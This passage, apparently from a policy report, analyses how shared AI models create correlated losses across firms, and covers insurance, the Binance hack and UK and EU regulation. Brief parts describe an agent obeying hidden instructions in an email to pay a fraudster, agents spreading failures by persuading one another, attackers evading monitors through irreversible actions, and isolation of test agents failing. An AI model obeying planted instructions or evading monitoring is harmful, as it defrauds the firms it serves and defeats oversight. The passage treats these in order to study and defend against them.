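The effect on the worst years is much larger. A fault that happens in 0.5% of years accounts for half of the worst 1%. In those years the 600 firms lose $6 billion, and the other 400 lose their usual $40 million or so. The rest of the worst 1% are bad years without the fault, with losses of about $200 million. The average is:

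0.5 × $6.04 billion + 0.5 × $0.2 billion ≈ $3.1 billion

The fault raises the expected loss by 30% and capital at risk about sixteenfold. The next table shows what happens if the number of firms doubles and 60% of them still use the same model.

| Measure | 1,000 firms | 2,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed value | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss without the shared fault | $100 million | $200 million |
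| Capital at risk without the shared fault | $190 million | $330 million |
| Expected loss with the shared fault | $130 million | $260 million |
| Capital at risk with the shared fault | $3.1 billion | $6.2 billion |

When the number of firms doubles, exposed value and expected loss double too. Capital at risk also doubles with the shared fault, as Nagaraj and Lee's theorem on common shocks implies, but grows by only about 70% without it, because independent losses partly average out. If the extra thousand firms all chose other models, the fault would still affect only 600 firms, and capital at risk would rise to only about $3.2 billion.

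Making individual agents safer lowers the expected loss far more than it lowers capital at risk. If each firm's own chance of failure fell from 1% to 0.2%, the expected loss would drop from $130 million to $50 million, but capital at risk would barely change, at about $3.0 billion.

An improvement of that size may already have happened. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July report on insurance for agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. The data include chatbots and deliberate misuse, and the researchers consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the estimate is right, it mostly concerns ordinary years.

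### What the public figures measure

The lead author of the July report works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which maintains a safety standard for agents and would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. The co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies, but they do not necessarily endorse every claim. Several of the largest figures in circulation appear in the report, and they measure quite different things:

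| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's forecast for 2030 | $5 trillion | Trade that agents will handle |
| AIUC's growth estimate | About $200 billion | US output at stake over ten years, depending on how well insurers respond |
| Disaster scenario | About $100 billion | Direct damage in one imagined event |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Tens of billions of dollars | US losses from a real shared fault, without agents |
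| Binance theft, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | A real loss at one firm |

Estimating capital at risk requires both the size of a shared failure and its probability. None of these figures is such an estimate, and no published figure appears to combine the two for agents across the economy.

McKinsey's forecast comes closest to measuring exposed value but probably far exceeds it, because only part of a year's trade is exposed at any one time. If agents handled $5 trillion evenly over a year and firms caught every mistake within a day, about $14 billion would be exposed at once. If mistakes took 81 days to surface, as the false police tip did, about $1.1 trillion would be exposed.

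Even the cost of a past failure is uncertain. The estimate of tens of billions of dollars for the CrowdStrike outage is several times the $5.4 billion that Parametrix calculated for Fortune 500 companies, partly because the lower figure leaves out smaller firms and public bodies.

### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, because insurers would rush to exclude AI from their policies, firms would stop adopting it, and investors would pull out. The main precedent is the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Airlines and builders that needed insurance to operate or borrow had to stop work until the government stepped in.

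The 2001 attacks are better evidence for this chain of events than for the amount. By the report's figures, they cost about $150 billion in today's money, less than three times the roughly $56 billion in direct loss of life and property. For $100 billion of damage to cause, say, $3 trillion of lost output, the multiple would have to be thirty. Trout and colleagues rely on published scenarios of cyber catastrophes for losses on that scale. They do not model the losses, give a probability or specify which agents would fail, so the $100 billion is an illustration, not a forecast.

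AIUC's growth estimate has a clearer method but depends just as much on its assumptions. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years, partly because it rates the country as well prepared, with a score of 0.77. AIUC lowered this score to 0.71 for a scenario in which insurance lags and raised it to 0.79 for one in which insurance does well, then scaled the 5.4% in proportion. The resulting estimates differ by about $205 billion. AIUC chose the size of both changes to the score, and halving both would halve that difference.

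### CyberCube and Lloyd's

CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, has published a framework for AI catastrophes but no estimates of losses in dollars. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts possible events into six families, from legal disputes over training data to physical accidents. The family closest to the thousand-firm example is failure in the AI supply chain, such as an outage, a flawed model version or the sudden withdrawal of a model.

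In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days, and it returned on 1 July after negotiations with the US government. Few firms can have come to depend on the model in three days, but the same order against a model in use for a year could have stopped agents at thousands of firms.

Laux and colleagues also explain why insurers struggle to measure their exposure. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but cannot easily show whether the company uses it to draft newsletters or to approve insurance claims. Insurers can ask in a questionnaire, but the answer may be out of date within months. CyberCube has an interest in persuading insurers that they need better data, but the difficulty seems real, since model providers face it too.

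Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on cyber catastrophe scenarios, including estimates of probable maximum losses, but it seems to have no comparable scenario for AI agents. Trout and colleagues want the Council of Lloyd's and UK regulators to commission such scenarios for AI, with loss estimates for events expected once in 100 or 250 years. These would give insurers a common basis for comparing their exposure, even if the probabilities were rough.

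### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Fortune's crypto editor calls it the biggest hack in the industry's history and attributes it to North Korea (Roberts, 2026, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*). Binance says the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools before taking the money (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). These steps helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*).

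People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack, and whether the attackers' or the victim's use of it mattered more. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasised the attackers' use, telling the Oxford Union that AI was aiding hackers, according to *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026). The security executive Ori Segal takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, arguing that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI. Landymore blames the staff in Futurism's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026). Vibe coding means letting AI write software from plain-language requests, often with little checking.

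In these accounts, the use of the AI tool was one of several steps in the attack. Its importance depends on whether the attackers could have reached the engineers without it, which remains unclear. The most detailed account also comes from Binance, which has reason to stress how sophisticated the attack was. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole $6.3 billion as a loss caused by an agent, especially as it is not clear that the tool could act on its own. But the theft shows how much money an attacker can reach through a few employees' computers.

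Customers seem to have escaped most of the loss. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. It presumably bore most of the cost itself, since replenishing accounts does not recover the stolen coins. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. A smaller exchange with the same loss might have gone bankrupt and left its customers unpaid.

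### What insurers cover

Even if it doesn't mention AI, an older business insurance policy may cover a loss caused by an agent. Insurers call this silent cover because they never decided to accept the risk and charged nothing for it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent.

Silent cover often leads to disputes. Suppose an agent reads an email with hidden instructions and pays a fraudster. The firm's cyber policy covers "unauthorised access to a computer system", but nobody broke in, and the agent had permission to pay. The cyber insurer might call the loss a crime, and the crime insurer might call it a software error. Leung and colleagues describe the same uncertainty across several kinds of policy. Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks after the NotPetya malware of 2017, and Lloyd's told its members to state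 clearly whether property policies covered such attacks.

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Several large insurers filed their own, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of these forms. An exclusion settles the dispute over coverage in advance by leaving the firm with the loss.

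A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against named AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured firms against models becoming less accurate over time. Newer policies cover invented answers, data leaks and copyright claims. Policies written only for AI pay up to $50 million, which would have covered less than 1% of the Binance loss.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. The clearest new problem they found was the failure of a widely used model, because it can cause claims at many insurers at once. They relied on public descriptions, including some marketing material, and warn that actual contracts may cover less.

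Affirmative policies can also exclude losses from the shared fault. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that originate in the underlying model, such as an outage or a systematic defect, until insurers can price them. In the thousand-firm example, this would bring an insurer's capital at risk back down from $3.1 billion to about $190 million. The firms would bear the other $3 billion or so.

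Such an exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent invents a discount, the fault may lie in the model, in the firm's instructions or in an old price list that the agent looked up. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the firm may never agree on the cause.

They may also disagree about how many events occurred. Suppose a policy pays at most $5 million per event, and an agent gives 40 clients the same bad advice, costing each $1 million. The insurer pays $5 million if this counts as one event and $40 million if it counts as 40, unless the policy also has a yearly limit. Billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

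### Why accumulation risk is hard to price

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces claims from many of an insurer's policyholders at once. It makes insurance expensive because the insurer must hold enough money for a year when this happens, and investors expect a return on that money every year.

Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 firms in the example, and its investors want 8% a year on the capital it holds above the expected loss. This leaves out the insurer's running costs and profit.

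| | No shared fault | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per firm | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Capital above expected loss | $93 million | $3.0 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital per firm | About $7,000 | About $240,000 |
| Yearly premium per firm | About $107,000 | About $370,000 |

The fault adds $30,000 to each firm's expected loss and about $260,000 to its premium. Many firms would refuse to pay the increase, especially those that believe their provider is reliable. Yet the insurer would still hold only $3.1 billion, about half of what it would need if the $6 billion fault occurred, because that figure is an average of years with and without the fault.

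Regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. This requirement can exclude losses from a shared fault entirely. If the fault occurred once in 250 years instead of once in 200, the 1-in-200-year loss would be only about $210 million, so an insurer could meet the requirement and still fail when the fault occurred.

Insurers usually pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. A reinsurer can balance a warehouse fire in one city against policies elsewhere. This protection works less well when many customers use the same AI model, because one fault could produce claims at every insurer the reinsurer supports. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, argues that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but cannot readily price one that hits many customers together.

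Past claims offer little help either. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve agents that firms no longer use. They suggest testing current systems, much as security firms test a network by trying to break in. Testing one firm's agent can measure how often it fails, but not how often a provider's fault will make hundreds of agents fail on the same day.

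More detailed records have the same limit. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price each task using the agent's recorded actions and the customer's assets. In simulated tasks, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Under a single flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. There are no real claims to check these results against, and the researchers set the rules that determined the losses. Xu and colleagues also confirm that adding more insurance policies does not remove the risk of a common fault, as Nagaraj and Lee found for adding more agents, so better pricing would only share the cost of such a fault more fairly.

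### Whether the risk is low for now

Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is "currently low or manageable through exclusions" but expect this to change quickly. Most agents still do narrow work, so one failure is unlikely to spread across an insurer's customers. Many software firms also keep a backup model from another provider, and developers fix flaws fast. The risk is likely to grow as firms rely on a few providers, connect more agents and give them more important tasks.

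The forecast that accumulation risk will grow is easier to accept than the judgement that it is low today. Exclusions make the risk manageable for insurers, but they do not make a shared failure less likely or less costly. They also cannot limit claims under policies that lack them, and the same report puts over 90% of the exposure in older policies that never mention AI. Payment limits in those policies give insurers some protection, but an insurer that cannot tell which customers depend on which model has no good way to confirm that its accumulation risk is low.

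Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of respondents from the Lloyd's market thought policyholders managed it adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, and insurers may choose better-run customers, so the comparison is weak evidence at most.

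### Who pays when insurance does not

The firm that deploys an agent usually pays first. Providers' contracts often exclude liability for consequential damages, such as sales lost because of a fault. Xu and colleagues identify these terms as a main reason that users are left with uncompensated losses. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's promise to cover some legal claims over its generative AI.

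How a loss is split can depend on where the fault lay. Suppose a firm loses $10 million. It has a $5 million AI policy that excludes faults in the underlying model, and its provider's contract limits compensation to $100,000 in fees. The firm can absorb $6 million before it goes bankrupt.

| Who bears the loss | The firm set up its agent wrongly | The provider's model was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $5 million | Nothing |
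| Model provider | Nothing | $0.1 million |
| The firm | $5 million | $6 million |
| Customers, suppliers and lenders | Nothing | $3.9 million |

The firm survives its own mistake but fails because of the model provider's. If the same fault hit 600 such firms, their customers, suppliers and lenders would lose about $2.3 billion, although most of them had no say in which model the firms used.

Customers can sue, and sometimes win. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had invented. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than the year before. But suing a bankrupt firm is of little use, and customers who sue the model provider may find it harder to prove who caused the harm.

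Experience with cyber insurance suggests that uninsured losses from AI agents could be large. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that cyber insurance covers only 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured business, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Agents are newer and their risks are harder to price, so insurance could easily cover a smaller share of the losses they cause.

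The state bears the remaining losses if a failure threatens essential services. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters of up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. Few people would believe a government that promised not to rescue anyone if hospitals or payment systems stopped working. Unless the law changes, firms pay no premium for this implied protection, so they have less reason to avoid depending on the same model as everyone else.

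## Measures that reduce exposure

Each measure against agent failures addresses a different part of the risk, so one that works well against a faulty model may do nothing to prevent a wave of selling.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The most an agent can damage | Harm within the permitted actions |
| Separating groups of agents | Spread from one agent to another | Faults that all the groups share |
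| Using different models | Damage from one provider's fault | Mistakes that most models make |
| Staggered updates | The number of firms a bad update reaches | Faults that nobody notices during the rollout |
| Market-wide stops | Losses from simultaneous trading | Falls that don't trigger the stop |
| Tested fallbacks | The length of a disruption | Damage already done |

### Narrower permissions

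A firm can reduce an agent's reach by removing access the agent doesn't need. A payments agent might have a daily limit of $10,000, and a coding agent might be able to read the live database but not change it. Nagaraj and Lee point to trading desks, where nobody can undo a completed trade, so software rejects any order above a set size before it reaches the exchange. They also count built-in delays as prevention, since a payment that takes a day to become final leaves a day to cancel it.

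Narrow permissions limit the loss from a failure whatever its cause, including a common shock. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, capping each firm's loss at $1 million instead of $10 million would cut capital at risk from $3.1 billion to about $310 million, even if 600 firms still shared a model. Narrow permissions are also the best supported of these measures, because spending caps and separate passwords were among the defences that greatly reduced harm in the rebuilt incidents.

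Limits on what an agent can do make it less useful. An agent that cannot pay an urgent $12,000 invoice has to wait for a person, and staff who keep hitting a limit will want to raise it, much as many Claude Code users wrote broad rules to skip approval. Limits also need careful design, because an agent that cannot send $50,000 at once may still be able to send $5,000 ten times.

### Separating groups of agents

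Separation means removing links through which a failure could spread. In the earlier economy of 10,000 firms that all use agents, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 8,000 of them. If the same firms were divided into 100 equal groups with no links between groups, one failure could reach at most 100 firms. Partial separation also helps, because removing just over half of all links would lower the branching ratio from 2 to below 1.

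Some banks already restrict other companies' agents from using customers' accounts, according to the Bank of England. This protects the accounts, but customers lose the convenience of an agent that pays their bills or moves their savings. The banks may also want to keep competitors' agents out.

Separation can fail without anyone noticing, as it did at first with OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents. Nagaraj and Lee show that even after technical links are cut, an outbreak can continue through agents persuading one another, provided the persuasion ratio is above 1.

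### Different models and staggered updates

Spreading agents across several providers limits the damage from a problem at one of them, as Kohli's test of false information showed, but gives much less protection against mistakes that the models share. A firm that wants a second model has to test both on its own work and pay to maintain both.

Even essential services can use two suppliers at once. The payments company Form3 runs its services across several cloud providers simultaneously, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). This protects against a cloud outage but not against a fault in Form3's own software.

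Staggered updates limit the damage from a fault because the provider can find it while only a few customers have the update. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of computers and caught the fault there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later said it would release such files in stages.

There appears to be no published test of staggered updates for AI agents, so the case for them rests on experience with ordinary software. Providers have to run two versions at once, but this is a modest burden, as some already do it for customers who want a fixed version. Security fixes are a bigger problem, because customers who get them last stay exposed while attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw. Providers therefore need a faster route for urgent fixes, but CrowdStrike's fault spread through such a route. Staggering also does little against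 a mistake that takes 81 days to discover, unless the rollout is equally slow.

### Market-wide stops

Stock exchanges already halt trading in a crash. In the United States, a 7% fall in the main share index pauses the whole market, and separate rules pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested the single-share rule, which pauses trading, in a simulated market with 200 or 400 AI traders. A false headline could crash the price, but the rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs. When the crash had an outside cause, the rule paused trading twice per run, but 400 agents built on a DeepSeek model still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Controls inside the trading software, including hard limits, reduced the fall to 9.2%.

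The pause rule responds only to price, so it cannot detect that hundreds of agents are selling for the same bad reason. The real US rule also compares each price with the average over the previous five minutes, so a slower crash lowers that average too and may not trigger a pause. The simulation cannot show how many agents would endanger a large company's shares, because the number needed grows with the amount of other trading.

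Halts also prevent investors who need cash that day from selling. If people or agents expect a halt, they may hurry to sell before it starts, which makes prices fall further. Most markets outside finance have nobody who could impose a halt. For example, if every shipper's agent tried to book the same lorries, there would be no exchange to pause the bookings.

### Remedies tested in a simulated market

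*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* compares several remedies in the simulated share market described earlier, with agents managing 5% of the market. Each simulation with a remedy used the same price history and clients as the one without it. The table shows how much each remedy changed the five-day index fall that only 1% of periods exceed.

| Change to the agents | Effect on the worst index falls |
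|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear effect |
| More personal advice for each client | Up to 6% larger |
| Random variation added to agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk rules for different clients | 52% smaller |
| A limit on agents' combined daily trading | 27% to 59% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Giving agents more varied views did not help, because their views mostly lead them to move money between shares. The whole index falls when agents' risk rules make them sell shares of every kind.

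More varied views could even make index falls slightly larger. The price effect of trading grows more slowly than its volume, so further selling lowers a share's price less when agents are already trading it heavily. If agents disagree, their trades in single shares cancel out, and selling triggered by the risk rules then has its full effect. When Kohli made price effects grow in direct proportion to volume, the link between similar views and smaller index falls mostly disappeared, which supports this explanation. Random variation also made agents trade so often that clients lost the equivalent of up to 2.3 percentage points of return a year.

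The best remedy depends on which risk rule the agents follow. For agents that sell when prices swing more widely, setting different thresholds cut the worst falls by 65%, while slowing their trades cut them by 19%. For agents that sell after a client has lost a set amount, slowing trades cut the worst falls by 34%, but setting different thresholds had no clear effect, probably because those clients already reached their limits at different times.

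The trading limit worked best as a backstop. On its own, the strictest version applied on 54% of days, too often for an emergency measure. Combined with the other two changes, a looser limit applied on only 0.7% of days. Kohli also shows that a supervisor could run the limit without seeing any client's trades. Each investment platform would add up its own clients' trades, and the supervisor would receive only a market-wide total with a little random noise. The noise made no difference with ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the limit on 23 more days in every 100.

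The combined remedy reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients, though these tests compare the model only with itself. In the replay of the 2020 crash, the remedy cut the agents' contribution from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, but with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

Kohli uses these results to qualify Nagaraj and Lee's proposal to limit dependence on any single model. The two positions are compatible, because relying less on any one model would reduce the damage if it were faulty, while more varied risk rules would reduce the damage from agents that all work as intended.

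### Tested fallbacks

A fallback lets a service continue without its agents. Suppose a hospital's agent books 400 appointments a day, and its three receptionists can book a total of 180 by phone. The hospital has to decide in advance which patients come first. Testing the fallback would reveal this shortage, and might also show that staff no longer know how to use the old booking system.

The Bank of England wants financial firms to be able to restore data from backups that nobody can alter, rebuild important systems from scratch, or switch to a separate environment. It is also working with the industry to identify the minimum activities that must continue in a severe disruption, starting with payments and trading in UK government debt. This joint work is more useful than testing firms one at a time, because a fallback that works for one firm can fail when many firms need theirs at once.

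Firms that plan to switch to another AI provider during an outage may find that it lacks the capacity to serve everyone switching at once. If a provider with 40% of the market goes down, the others need about 67% more capacity to take over all its work. Each customer may have tested the switch successfully, but only while other customers were not switching. Manual fallbacks avoid this problem but require firms to keep paying and training people for work that agents normally do.

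### When one measure weakens another

More providers mean more connections to secure. If each connection independently has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, a firm with five has about a 4.9% chance of at least one. This leaves the firm worse off than with a single provider if every connection gives access to all its data. The firm can avoid much of the problem by giving each provider only the data that provider needs.

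Nagaraj and Lee find that better monitoring pushes an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards irreversible actions, where detection comes too late to matter. They also find that taking the median reading of several monitors instead of the average stops a minority of hacked monitors from hiding an attack, but detection then takes about 57% longer in their model.

### Why firms left alone may protect too little

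A firm pays the full cost of preventing its own failures, but other firms receive part of the benefit. Suppose each failure costs the affected firm $1 million and the branching ratio is 0.6, so one failure causes 1.5 others on average. A safeguard costs $60,000 a year and cuts the chance of starting a failure from 5% to 1%.

| | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | $60,000 |
| Benefit to the firm | $40,000 |
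| Benefit to other firms | $60,000 |

The firm would lose $20,000 by installing the safeguard, although firms as a group would gain $40,000. If the branching ratio were 0.8, the benefit to others would be $160,000, and the firm would still have no reason to act. Nagaraj and Lee generalise this result in their Theorem 5.22, which shows that firms underinvest in prevention by an amount proportional to how much each endangers the others, and that a legal minimum can close the gap.

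Economists have long made this argument about security, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicted the same underinvestment by AI companies. How much this matters for agents depends on how easily failures spread between firms, which nobody has measured. But firms can underinvest even if failures don't spread, because when a shared model bankrupts a firm, its customers and lenders bear losses that the firm had little reason to consider. An investment platform whose agents sell slowly in a crash helps the whole market, but it may lose clients to one whose agents sell first.

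Firms have some reasons to protect others. A supermarket can refuse to connect its agent to a careless wholesaler's, and a firm that causes a well-known failure may lose customers. These pressures work only if outsiders can see how careful a firm is, and with agents they usually can't.

### The case against new rules

Rules could delay or prevent useful services. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, though companies can also have commercial reasons to launch elsewhere first. Late access matters for security because defenders use the newest models to find flaws before attackers do.

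Existing law already covers much of what agents do. UK financial firms remain responsible for risks from their suppliers, as the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* points out, and a bank cannot escape its duties by giving the work to an agent. The Bank of England judges that agents still have a limited role in the functions most important to the financial system. Supervisors may therefore have time to learn more before they write detailed rules.

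Early rules can also lock in the wrong method. A law written in 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command from a coding agent. Anthropic's later experiment found that an automated check caught many more dangerous commands than people did. This is a good reason to write rules that specify results, such as how quickly a bank must restore payments, and let firms choose the method. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, because waiting for evidence would not correct the incentive to underinvest.

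### UK and EU rules on critical suppliers

The UK regime for critical third parties covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates these suppliers, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, and the three regulators then oversee them jointly. The Treasury has designated nine so far: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026, and BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

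The UK's list of tech firms critical to its financial system includes no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for major AI and cloud providers to be added by the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The Bank of England is still assessing AI providers and says the regime would address only some of the risks from the most advanced AI.

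Oversight covers only the resilience of those supplier services that many financial firms rely on. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models through their clouds, so regulators might be able to oversee some of those models, but only if the services count as systemic. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on who should pay for the oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

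The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Regulators there have designated 19 providers as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Both regimes apply only to finance, so they would not cover a supplier that most hospitals depended on.

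### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute falls below the threshold described earlier. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, abilities, autonomy and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a designated model must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against attack, and report serious incidents.

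The criterion on business users is the part of the Act that comes closest to measuring breadth of deployment. But it counts 10,000 firms that use a model to draft newsletters the same as 10,000 that let it make payments. It may also miss firms that use the model through another company's product, because they need not be registered users of the model itself. Reaching 10,000 business users also does not automatically place a model in the class, because the Commission must still weigh the other criteria.

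The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI cover particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already regulated by EU safety law. Many firms will therefore deploy agents for a year or more before these duties begin.

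### Incident reporting and liability

On 19 October 2026, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. Smith describes much wider powers to inspect AI companies and test their models, with penalties for companies that refuse, and objects that Parliament had little time to examine the powers.

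A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting, a "power to stop", and liability among ten gaps in UK rules. Mandatory reports would reduce the bias in today's voluntary records. But regulators could tell whether agents were becoming safer only if they also collected data on how many actions agents take.

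Liability would strengthen the incentive to prevent harm by making whoever caused it pay. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the injured party first has to trace the harm. The Bank of England therefore wants records that identify which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions, and says questions of liability need answers "rapidly".

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should hold the firm that uses an agent mainly responsible but also give its suppliers duties based on what each knows and controls, because the firm may not know about risks that its suppliers created. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would give companies like Microsoft more duties, so the funding is not an obvious reason to distrust it.

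Liability works badly when agents react the same way. In a fire sale, each agent may have followed its client's instructions correctly, so investors who lost money have nobody to sue.

### Which rules look at breadth

| Rule or proposal | What it examines | Does it consider breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| UK and EU regimes for critical suppliers | Services that many financial firms use | Yes, within finance |
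| UK supplier reporting from March 2027 | Financial firms' important suppliers | Yes, within finance |
| EU AI Act, training threshold | One model's training | No |
| EU AI Act, business users | The number of firms with access to one model | Yes, one model at a time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | One AI system and its use | No |
| Liability | One harmful event | No |

None of these rules measures how similarly different firms' agents behave. Regulators could approve every model and every supplier and still miss that thousands of agents share the same risk rule. The Bank of England has warned that agents can together destabilise markets even when each acts as intended. It says authorities will need to assess whether system-wide safeguards are adequate, but it has not yet proposed a rule on how agents behave as a group.
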